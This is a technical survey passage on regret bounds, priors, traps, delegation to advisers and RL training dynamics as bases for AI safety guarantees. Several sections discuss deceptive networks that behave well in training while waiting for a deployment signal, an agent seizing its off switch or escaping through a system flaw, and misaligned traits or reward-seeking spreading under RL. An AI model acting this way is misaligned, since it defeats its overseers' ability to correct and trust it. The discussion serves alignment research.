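Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor to action. It has a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Changing the universal computer has only a limited effect on Solomonoff's predictor, but Jan Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from doing so.

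A dogmatic prior combines an ordinary universal mixture with a "hell" hypothesis, which makes the same predictions as the mixture until the agent departs from a given policy, and then predicts zero reward forever. After rescaling, hell has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture has ε/(1 + ε). The combination is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

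Suppose an agent has two buttons and ε is 0.1. Button A gives a reward of 0.2 each round. Under the ordinary hypothesis, which is true, button B gives a reward of 1 each round. Under the hell hypothesis, the first press of B ends all reward.

| Plan | Reward per round, ordinary hypothesis (weight 9.1%) | Reward per round, hell hypothesis (weight 90.9%) | Expected reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
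| Always press A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always press B | 1 | 0 | 0.091 |

The agent presses A. Both hypotheses predicted a reward of 0.2, so their weights stay the same, and the agent presses A again. A single press of B would have shown which hypothesis was true, but the agent never presses it. After a million rounds it has missed 800,000 units of reward, even though it predicted every reward perfectly and so has zero regret as a forecaster.

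The hell hypothesis can cause a large loss only if it has a large weight, because the weight needed to keep the agent from trying B is smaller when the agent's current situation is better. If A gave a reward of 0.95 a round, a weight just above 5 per cent would be enough, but the agent would then miss only 0.05 a round.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI with one universal prior can perform almost as badly as possible by the standards of another, and that "do nothing" can be almost the best policy under some universal prior. These results depend on a badly chosen prior, and they don't show that a prior chosen without malice would be dogmatic. But the theory doesn't specify which universal computer to use, so it can't rule out the bad choices.

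Two known remedies are to add extra exploration and to make the agent optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. Either would lead this agent to press B, but would do so even if the hell hypothesis were true. The cautious guardrail of the previous section has the opposite fault, since it would forbid B forever.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Suppose that one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 each round, the other ends all reward permanently, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If it presses A first with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is about pT in the world where A is fatal and (1 − p)T in the world where B is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, and no algorithm can do better in both worlds, because the only way to learn which button is fatal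 is to press one.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classify how researchers avoid it. Most assume that the agent can recover from any error, or that the environment resets periodically. Some measure regret only from the agent's current state onwards, so an agent in hell incurs no regret because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Fewer give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, and fewer still let it ask for help.

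Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for the recoverable case eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If an agent chooses at random between two buttons in 1 per cent of rounds, and one button is fatal, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Exploring less over time doesn't necessarily help. In earlier work, Plaut and colleagues distinguish the average chance of catastrophe per round, which ordinary regret bounds can send to zero, from the total chance over all rounds. An average of 1/√T over T rounds shrinks to zero as T grows, but for 10,000 rounds it is still a 1 per cent risk per round, which makes a catastrophe practically certain.

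### Policy regret

Ordinary regret conceals this kind of damage because the comparator inherits the learner's past. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define an alternative called policy regret, which counts how the environment would have reacted to other actions. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. Then

ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

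policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret evaluates the comparator's choice of y using the environment's responses to the learner's actions, whereas policy regret uses the responses the environment would have given if y had been played from the start.

Suppose the first round carries no loss, but pressing A in that round makes the loss 1 in every later round, whichever button the learner presses. Otherwise, every loss is zero. After 10,000 rounds, a learner that began with A has an ordinary regret of zero and a policy regret of 9,999. Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that for every learner there is some environment in which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also note that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by acting so that the environment makes every later loss as large as possible, because the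 alternatives it is compared with are then assigned the same losses. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

The prospects are better when losses depend only on the current action and the last m before it. The learner can then divide the game into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and feed the batch's average loss to a standard algorithm as if it were a single round. Earlier batches affect only the first m rounds of each new one. With two actions, a memory of ten rounds and batches of 345, the policy regret over a million rounds is at most about 87,000. The same standard algorithm has an ordinary regret bound of about 3,100 over that many rounds. The method guarantees nothing against traps, because a single action can affect losses in every later round.

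### An adviser who can take over

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning makes traps manageable by adding an adviser. In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the adviser and watches it act. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes some optimal action with a probability above a fixed level q. Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves.

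1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and plans to follow the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

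This procedure would let the agent with the dogmatic prior learn which hypothesis is true. In some intervals the agent draws the ordinary hypothesis and plans to press B. Under the hell hypothesis a sane adviser would never press B, so the agent delegates. It never presses an untested button on its own initiative, whichever hypothesis is true. If the ordinary hypothesis is true and q is 10 per cent, the adviser presses B within ten delegations on average, and that press alone refutes the hell hypothesis. If the hell hypothesis is true, the adviser presses A every time. Fifty such presses raise the odds in favour of hell from 10 to 1 to at least 1,900 to 1, and eventually the agent discards the ordinary hypothesis and stops asking.

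The regret bound depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per round is at most a constant times

(N⁶ × ln N × (1/q + number of actions) × (τ + 1) / horizon)^(1/4)

Here τ measures how much an agent can lose from a non-fatal mistake. It is related to the mixing time, which is how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run pattern under the best policy. The number of delegations grows like the fourth root of the horizon, so an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead makes about ten times as many delegations.

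The number of hypotheses affects the bound most. Ten times as many hypotheses raise it by a factor of more than 30, whereas an adviser who chooses the best action a tenth as often raises it by a factor of at most 1.8. The guarantee also needs a very long horizon. With ten hypotheses, two actions, q = 0.1 and τ = 10, and ignoring the constant, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about three trillion rounds, and the agent would delegate roughly 500,000 times. As with the imitation learner of the previous section, the bound is useless if the prior weight on the truth is very low, which here means that the list of hypotheses is very long.

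Unlike the imitation learner, Kosoy's agent can outperform its adviser, because it uses the adviser to learn which actions are safe and its own hypotheses to work out which are best. If all the buttons were safe, an adviser who pressed them at random would still qualify as sane, but an agent that always delegated to that adviser would never improve.

Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, so a patient enough agent could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm allows infinitely many. It has no posterior, and asks a mentor for help whenever the current state is too different from those it has already asked about. It assumes that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to similar states. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent and then follows its own path, so an agent that ruins its surroundings gets no credit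 for making the best of them. Both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than the number of time steps, T.

The slowdown depends on n, the number of dimensions in which states can differ. Regret over T rounds is of order T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, average regret falls to about 3 per cent of its maximum after a million rounds with one dimension, but takes 10²² rounds to fall to 10 per cent with ten dimensions.

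### Hypotheses that leave things open

The theorem about advisers still requires the agent's list of hypotheses to include the true one, which is hard to ensure when the environment contains other agents at least as complex as the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may itself lie outside it, in which case Bob's assumption is false if Alice uses that strategy.

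Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, weakens the requirement by letting a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, so it also contains every weighted average of its members. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

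Kosoy explains the benefit with a stream of bits in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan. The bits in even positions follow a regular pattern, while those in odd positions behave in a way that none of the learner's hypotheses describe. A Bayesian learner can fail to predict the even bits as well as the odd ones.

Suppose that each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and that every odd bit happens to be 0. A Bayesian has two hypotheses:

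| | Chance that an even bit is 1 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reality | 0.9 | 0 |

The first hypothesis is exactly right about the even bits and gains an average of 0.53 bits of evidence per pair from them. But the second is closer on the odd bits, which give it 0.85 bits per pair. After 100 pairs, the odds typically favour the second hypothesis by about three billion to one, and the learner treats the even bits as coin tosses.

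An infra-Bayesian can replace the first hypothesis with the set of all distributions in which even bits are 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the odd bits do. It can do the same for the second, so that the odd bits no longer count for or against either hypothesis. Suppose the agent can bet one unit on any bit. Under the first set, betting on 1 in an even position has an expected gain of 0.8, while a bet on an odd bit could lose every time. The agent therefore bets only on the even bits. If the real process is in the set, the agent gains at least 0.8 per even bit on average, even if the odd bits are uncomputable or react to its bets. Averaging the set into one distribution would lose this guarantee, because the average makes definite predictions about the odd bits again.

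If an agent plans for the worst case, sees some data and then plans for the worst case again from scratch, it could abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. To prevent this, infra-Bayesian updating stores with each distribution a number recording the reward expected in the possibilities the data have ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for problems in which the environment has no changing state. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment whose behaviour the hypotheses did not fully specify. This result supports the idea, but the setting was designed to suit it and the test contained no traps.

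### Bounds for partial hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for learners with such hypotheses. In every round the learner chooses an action, and nature picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, possibly in response to everything the learner has done so far. Regret is how far the learner's reward falls short of the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. If the hypothesis guarantees an average of at least 0.6 per round from one action and 0.3 from another, the learner should earn at least 6,000 minus its regret over 10,000 rounds. If several hypotheses are true, the learner does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

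The learner estimates what nature will do with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. Another bettor profits when the odds overstate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can win more than that total, so the odds can't stay wrong for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99 per cent confidence, the total squared error of the estimates is at most about 12, on a scale where one round contributes at most 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating has a similar bound. The estimates overstate the rewards by at most about 470 over 10,000 rounds.

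Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust linear bandits, in which an unknown vector determines, through linear equations, which distributions nature may choose for each action. In Kosoy's earlier paper on this problem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the regret bound grows with √T and with the square of the vector's dimension. The new bound grows linearly with the dimension, as in classical linear bandits, so in 20 dimensions it is about 20 times lower. It doesn't depend on the number of actions, but two geometric quantities with no classical counterpart affect it. One of them makes the bound very large when the set of allowed distributions barely touches the set of possible ones.

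The results also cover reinforcement learning in episodes, where the environment resets after H steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With ten states and four actions, the new bound is lower only after about 40 million episodes. This estimate adjusts for different assumptions about the size of rewards and ignores constants and logarithms.

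These results assume only that some hypothesis correctly describes part of the environment, whereas classical bounds assume that one describes all of it. The guarantee is weaker in return, because the learner is compared with the reward the hypothesis guarantees rather than with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time learner for a special case of robust linear bandits, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for those are unlikely to exist.

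Planning for the worst case doesn't solve the problem of traps either. Suppose again that pressing B may end all reward. An environment that can do this is consistent only with hypotheses that allow zero reward from every action, so the best reward they guarantee is zero, and a learner that falls into the trap has no regret. These algorithms can also take risks while learning. Kosoy and Pathak's simplest learner chooses the action with the best worst case under its current estimate of what nature can do. That estimate starts out too favourable, so the learner tries whatever still looks promising.

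### Whether a regret bound can make an agent safe

Kosoy hopes to use regret bounds as safety guarantees. The designer chooses an objective on which any dangerous agent would score badly, then proves that their own agent scores well. For example, an agent that seized control of its own off switch would score badly, so the bound would rule this out without any explicit reference to off switches. This approach seems too easy to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who suspects that it hides the hard part of the problem.

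Byrnes doubts that updating the weights on a fixed list of hypotheses, which seems harmless, could produce ideas that no human has had. That would take a process that tries out lines of thought, sets itself subgoals and learns which thoughts are useful. Such a process could acquire goals of its own, including preventing humans from switching it off. Byrnes expects that nobody will be able to prove a regret bound for such an algorithm without first dealing with those goals directly.

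Kosoy replies with an analogy from cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure, given some mathematical assumption, covers every possible attack without listing any, and finding such proofs is hard. Kosoy also argues that the Bayesian picture can represent unwanted goals, as hostile hypotheses in the prior. Kosoy agrees that a capable agent needs to learn which thoughts are useful, and is trying to include this learning in the theory.

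The analogy answers the charge that the approach is too easy, because a bound that holds excludes every behaviour that would violate it. The designer must still choose a loss under which one disastrous act exceeds the bound, and the bounds in this section that cover irreversible harm all require a trustworthy adviser. A bound also covers only the system's intended outputs, so the theorem would not apply to a system that escaped through a flaw in its operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the algorithm in encrypted form to prevent this, which would be extremely slow.

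Byrnes's main objection is that nobody may be able to prove the bound for the algorithm that actually runs. Kosoy concedes that researchers can prove little about deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to act, because they understand deep learning poorly. Kosoy still expects the method's regret to vanish in the long run relative to some natural prior, which nobody has yet described.

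## What theory says about neural networks

The most general bound for neural networks applies to a learner that would take too much computation to run. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions, and this learner treats every possible setting of them as a separate hypothesis. Lucius Bushnaq published the bound in September 2025, together with the bound Gillen disputed, which covers short, fast programs. Theorists can prove much less about real training, which keeps only one setting at a time.

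### Bayesian learning over parameters

Bushnaq's learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded box of parameter settings. Each setting gives a probability to each possible label for an input, and the learner predicts with the posterior average. No single setting has positive prior weight, so Bushnaq groups each network with its near-copies. These are the settings whose log-probabilities differ from the network's own by at most a tolerance ε on every possible input. For every network in the class, every ε and every number of inputs n,

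learner's expected loss ≤ network's expected loss + nε + log₂(volume of box / volume of group)

The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the network to that precision.

The proof is the usual Bayesian one, with a group of hypotheses in place of a single hypothesis. The mixture's probability for the whole series of labels is at least the group's share of the prior times the lowest probability that any member assigns to the series. That lowest probability is at least 2^−nε times the network's own, and taking logarithms gives the bound. Kakade and Ng used clouds of parameter settings for the same purpose in regression.

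Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each between −1 and 1. Of these, 800 have no effect on the output, and the other 200 must each be within 0.01 of the right value to keep the error within 0.001 bits per prediction. Settings this accurate make up 0.01^200 of the parameter space, so specifying the network takes 1,329 bits. The table shows the bound over a million predictions if a smaller error requires proportionally more precise parameters.

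| Tolerance per prediction | Total tolerance | Bits to specify the network | Ceiling on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 1,000 | 1,329 | 2,329 |
| 0.0001 bits | 100 | 1,993 | 2,093 |
| 0.00001 bits | 10 | 2,658 | 2,668 |

Parameters that have no effect add no bits. If all 1,000 had to be within 0.01, the first row would be 6,644 bits instead of 1,329. The uniform prior therefore favours functions that the network can compute with only a few parameters set precisely.

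The bound doesn't require the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution, because the proof uses only the probabilities given to the labels. Bushnaq's example is a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to label animals indoors. The bound covers both periods, but the learner still needs some indoor labels to correct itself. If networks that work indoors hold only a millionth of the posterior weight after the outdoor pictures, the learner can lose about 20 bits before those networks dominate its predictions. A hostile network could cause a single error of its choosing within that limit.

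Singular learning theory, the established mathematics of Bayesian learning in networks, assumes independent draws and describes the limit of infinite data. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The learner's total excess loss after n inputs is roughly λ ln n nats. For a network with 1,000 parameters that all matter separately, λ is 500 and the excess over a million inputs is about 6,900 nats. If many parameter settings compute the same function, λ might be 100 and the excess about 1,400 nats.

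In singular learning theory, a setting is nearly optimal if its average error on the training distribution is small, whereas Bushnaq requires it to match on every input the learner might meet. His set of nearly optimal settings is therefore presumably smaller and takes more bits to specify. He doesn't know how much smaller it is in real networks, or whether the sampling methods that estimate λ could measure it.

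Researchers can estimate complexity in a trained network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learns to reach a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moves up and left at random, then learns to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can, and finally learns to go straight to the cheese. Its regret falls in steps while its estimated complexity rises in steps. A Bayesian learner would similarly favor a simpler rule until it had enough data to justify a more complex one. If one rule takes 50 bits fewer to specify than another but loses 0.01 bits more per episode, it has the higher posterior probability for the first 5,000 episodes. The agent learned by gradient steps, though, so the resemblance is suggestive but does not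 show that the bound applies to it.

### Networks and universal prediction

Bushnaq also asked whether Bayesian learning over networks is nearly equivalent to his time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. This would require two conjectures to be true. The first is that the program-based learner predicts as well as any network, up to the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture and parameters as a program. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

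The second conjecture is the reverse, that a learner over networks predicts as well as any short, fast program, within a margin set by the program's length and the length of the description of the computer inside the network. Bushnaq thinks this is false in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs.

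The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a general computer, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers and failed because of the parameters that a short program leaves unused. Suppose a network stores a program using one neuron per bit, and has 10,000 neurons for a program of 1,000 bits. The other 9,000 neurons must stay inactive. A neuron's bias sets its threshold, and a strongly negative bias keeps the neuron inactive for almost any values of its other parameters, but the bias itself is then constrained. If the bias had to lie in the lower half of its range, each inactive neuron would add one bit, and the 1,000-bit program would take at least 10,000 bits to specify. A commenter suggested recurrent networks instead, which Bushnaq had not tried.

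Even if the second conjecture were proved, some concern would remain, because a prior that gives substantial weight to every short, fast program also gives it to any hostile programs among them. Christiano has argued that networks share this weakness with the universal prior, because both start from a very broad class and a crude prior. The easiest way for a network to predict well may be to contain a reasoner with a better prior, and that reasoner could have almost any goal that accurate prediction helps to achieve. Christiano thinks it is unclear how serious this problem is in practice. He would prefer to address it by giving the system a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could improve on it.

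Sterkenburg questions whether Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for machine learning. With a suitable choice of universal computer and time limit, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of it, so describing a network this way doesn't distinguish it from any other computable method. An approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, that its predictions converge to the truth in every computable world. Two approximations can disagree forever about the same data. Sterkenburg says that, as practical advice, the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

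Sterkenburg's main example is an experiment by Mingard and colleagues on small networks that compute logical functions. They set the parameters at random and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, roughly in proportion to 2^−complexity. They measured complexity with a standard data-compression method. Sterkenburg finds this bias interesting, but he sees no reason to treat it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. A different compressor defines a different kind of simplicity, and we still have to ask which data suit a given network's bias.

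This criticism weakens the case for the conjectured equivalence. Bushnaq expects a change of computer to add only a small constant for most computers that anyone would consider using, but Sterkenburg points out that the difference can be arbitrarily large if one may choose the computers after seeing the sequence. The criticism does not affect Bushnaq's bound for networks, which compares the learner only with networks in its own class and includes the penalty for that class's biases.

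### One network instead of a posterior

Neither theory describes ordinary training. Gradient descent adjusts one setting of the parameters step by step and returns only that setting. In the comments on Cohen's post about the help-asking imitator, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared this to MAP prediction under a prior that favours simple networks. If the comparison is right, the mixture's logarithmic error bound no longer applies, and the learner has no other hypotheses to check before it acts.

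Gradient descent only loosely matches MAP, because its result depends on where it starts and on the order of the data, and it is not guaranteed to find the most credible network. A single network can also average several explanations internally, but its user then sees only the averaged probability, like the 10.8 per cent in the tank example.

Cohen accepted that neural networks have no error bounds and called them a much harder setting than his own. He suggested building on algorithms that do have such bounds, such as gated linear networks, which train each neuron separately instead of passing errors back through the whole network. Hubinger doubted that these would help.

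Kosoy rejected the sharp contrast between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, arguing that any effective learning algorithm must come close to Bayesian performance under some rich prior, although this is hard to prove for a given algorithm. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be approximately Bayesian at some level, but replied that this might not provide useful error bounds or a way to obtain the several most credible hypotheses that Cohen's imitator needs.

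Kosoy proposed supplying them by training repeatedly from random starting points, or by simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts worse solutions to explore more widely. Another option was to take confidence estimates from a Gaussian process, which describes certain infinitely wide networks exactly. Hubinger objected that networks trained the same way tend to behave alike, and that the variation between them seems to shrink as they get larger.

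The objection matters because the value of an ensemble depends on its members failing independently. Suppose each training run has a 90 per cent chance of producing a hostile network. Fifty independent runs would have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one honest network. If every run gives the same result, that chance is still 10 per cent, and agreement among the 50 networks is no evidence that they are honest.

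*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports more variety near a single trained network than this argument might suggest. Its method makes random changes to the parameters of a pretrained model, keeps the versions that do best on a task, and combines their predictions. Many of these versions are good at different tasks. This supports Kosoy's case for finding alternatives with little compute, but the versions all come from one network, and versions that are good at different tasks may still deceive in the same situations.

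Kosoy's other proposal was to train a single network to recognise its own uncertainty. The network would practise in many artificial worlds, drawn from a simplicity prior, where the designer knows the true probability q of each outcome. It could query the user for a reward of zero, or predict probabilities p for a reward of

1 − (1 − δ) × largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε) over all outcomes

where δ and ε are small positive numbers. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect forecast earns 0.1. A network that gives a 99 per cent probability to a safe tank when the true figure is 1 per cent earns −44. It therefore does better to query unless the chance of such an error is below about 0.2 per cent.

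Hubinger answered that training a network on this reward doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue it. A network with another goal could behave well in training and wait for a sign that training was over, such as the factorisation of a number too large for the trainers to factor. Kosoy replied that there would be no such sign if the artificial worlds and the real one came from the same prior. A network that made no serious error in 1,000 artificial worlds, each lasting as long as the network's planned use, would then have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of making one in the real world.

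Hubinger thought that a network trained only on artificial worlds could not compete with one trained on internet text, which reveals the date and much else. Kosoy argued that any algorithm powerful enough to produce a deceptive predictor could also find a safe one. The deceptive predictor has the information needed to identify its own false predictions, so a predictor with the same information could abstain in those cases. Hubinger expected the safe version to be more complex and harder for gradient descent to find. They eventually agreed that the difficulty was realizability, which for Kosoy's proposal means that the real world resembles a draw from the prior used in training. Hubinger seriously doubted that this assumption would be useful in practice.

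### What regret theory proves about optimisers

Gradient descent has a regret bound when the loss is convex, meaning its curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Let w be the current parameters, u any fixed parameter setting to compare with, g the gradient and η the step size. The proof has three steps.

1. Moving w by −ηg changes its squared distance from u by −2ηg·(w − u) + η²‖g‖².
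2. Convexity implies that loss(w) − loss(u) ≤ g·(w − u), so the distance shrinks whenever w does much worse than u.
3. The squared distance can't fall below zero, which limits how much regret can build up.

If no gradient is longer than G, adding up T rounds gives

regret ≤ ‖u − first w‖²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

This bound has the same form as Hedge's, with squared distance from the starting point replacing the logarithm of prior weight. With the best step size, it equals ‖u − first w‖ × G√T. If u is 10 units from the start and gradients have length at most 1, the regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round, regardless of the number of parameters.

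Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, divides each parameter's step size by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014 with a proof of a similar regret bound. Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed in 2018 that the proof was wrong and that Adam can fail even on convex losses.

A one-parameter version of their example shows why. The parameter x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is 3x in every third round and −x in the other two. The best fixed choice is −1. Suppose Adam keeps only 10 per cent of its old average of squared gradients each round and doesn't average the gradients themselves. The large gradient raises the average and so shrinks its own step, moving x down by only 1.05 times the basic step size. The two small gradients then move x up by 0.76 and 0.97 times the basic step size.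 So x drifts to +1, the worst choice, and regret reaches about 6,700 over 10,000 rounds. Plain gradient descent's regret on the same losses is at most 600. Adam's usual settings average over many more rounds and would handle this sequence, but Reddi and colleagues constructed harder ones for them. They also repaired the proof by changing Adam so that the average in the divisor never falls.

Step 2 fails for neural networks because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. Suppose the loss has two valleys, one with a floor at 0.5 and the other with a floor at 0. If gradient descent starts on the floor of the first valley, the gradient is zero and the parameters never move, so regret grows by 0.5 every round.

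Non-convexity rules out the efficient algorithm and its proof, but a regret bound is still possible in principle. For example, Hedge could treat every setting of a million-parameter network as an expert, with each parameter limited to 1,000 values. The natural logarithm of the number of experts is only 6.9 million, so for losses between 0 and 1 the average regret is at most 0.1 after about 345 million rounds. But Hedge would have to store one weight per expert, or 10^3,000,000 weights.

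Two partial results apply to methods that people can run. First, very wide networks can learn while their parameters barely move. Their output is then nearly linear in the parameters, so something close to the convex bound holds relative to other settings near the starting point. Second, Ashok Cutkosky, Harsh Mehta and Francesco Orabona showed in 2023 that regret bounds can be used on general non-convex losses if they are applied to the choice of each step. Their method reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat on average. The learner stuck in the valley already satisfies that condition, so this guarantee is far weaker than a regret bound against the best network.

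Christiano's case for regret bounds in deep learning is empirical. A critic had argued that trained networks would fail on strange inputs, and Christiano replied that one can retrain on those inputs and repeat until the failures stop. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent "de facto obtaining an online regret bound". A network might need to be larger to handle deliberately altered images, he thought, but enough capacity and data would probably suffice. He was more concerned about a single failure in which the network dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it.

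Wei Dai asked which set of hypotheses this regret is measured against. Christiano answered that there is no explicit set. Saying that a network can learn a task means roughly that it competes with some set of hypotheses that includes one able to do the task. Wei Dai then asked whether one needs to know the size of the set to derive a regret bound. Without a size, the claim is hard to refute, because a bound with a large enough constant is consistent with any finite record of errors. There is also no prior weight for calculating how many errors remain.

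### Selection during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes some of a network's behaviours more common and others rarer, which looks more like reweighting hypotheses than ordinary gradient descent does. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask which training pressures make traits, especially misaligned ones, spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures these pressures, and they tested it on several training pipelines.

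*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same question using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In this equation, selection changes the average level of a trait by the covariance between having the trait and growing in frequency. In one experiment, the policy was a table of probabilities for each action after each prompt. The training method, GRPO, reinforced actions that received more reward than others sampled for the same prompt, and reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Traits correlated with that quality spread and negatively correlated ones declined, closely matching the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, just as a hypothesis with zero prior weight cannot gain weight.

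For a table like this, one form of reinforcement learning is identical to Hedge. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(learning rate × reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If 10 per cent of responses have a trait and receive a reward of 0.8, while the rest receive 0.5, one update at a learning rate of 1 raises the trait's share to 13 per cent. The Price equation gives the same increase of 3 percentage points.

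Ordinary policy-gradient training differs from Hedge even when the policy is a table rather than a neural network. It changes the logarithm of each action's probability in proportion to both how far the action's reward is from the average and the probability itself, so rare actions become likely much more slowly. Suppose an action starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 0.3 more than its only rival. At a learning rate of 1, Hedge makes it the more likely action after about 46 rounds, while policy-gradient training takes about 1.7 million, even with the exact average gradient. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise describes a rich-get-richer effect that depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning.

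In practice the training algorithm must also sample an action to learn its reward, whereas Hedge sees the losses of all experts in every round. Training therefore never directly rewards an honest behaviour that doesn't appear in the samples. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for training on problems with checkable answers. They are "replicator-like", similar to those biologists use for competing types. Under these equations, a correct but specialised solution can become less likely as the model shifts to easier, more general ones, whereas under Hedge two experts with equal losses always keep the same relative weight.

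Biological populations are closer to Hedge than a network trained by reinforcement learning is. They carry many genotypes at once, while the network doesn't keep competing alternatives intact. If a genotype starts as one in 1,000 of a population and there is no mutation, the population's total growth is at least 1/1,000 of that genotype's own, because its descendants are part of the total. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for selection under arbitrary environmental change and tests them on bacteria.

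A neural network can also acquire behaviours it didn't start with. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update into a selection part, which reweights variants the policy already produces, and a transmission part, which shifts the policy towards new ones. Hedge only reweights the hypotheses it starts with. Because a network's behaviours all share the same parameters, reinforcing one can create or change another. A low starting probability is therefore weaker protection against a hostile trait than a low prior weight is against a hostile hypothesis. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accordingly treats the comparison with Bayesian updating as an analogy, in which selection corresponds to evidence and the network's built-in tendencies correspond to a prior.

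The difference from Hedge also affects predictions about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will be rewarded and does that. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, more varied training lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting probability, and the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Policy-gradient training could produce such a line. If each of k environments reinforces a general strategy, but only one reinforces each specialised strategy, the general strategy can start about k times rarer and still keep pace. A strategy 1,000 times rarer would therefore need about 1,000 environments. Under Hedge, it would need only three or four, assuming 10 rounds in each environment and a gain of 0.3 a round.

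## What experiments on trained networks show

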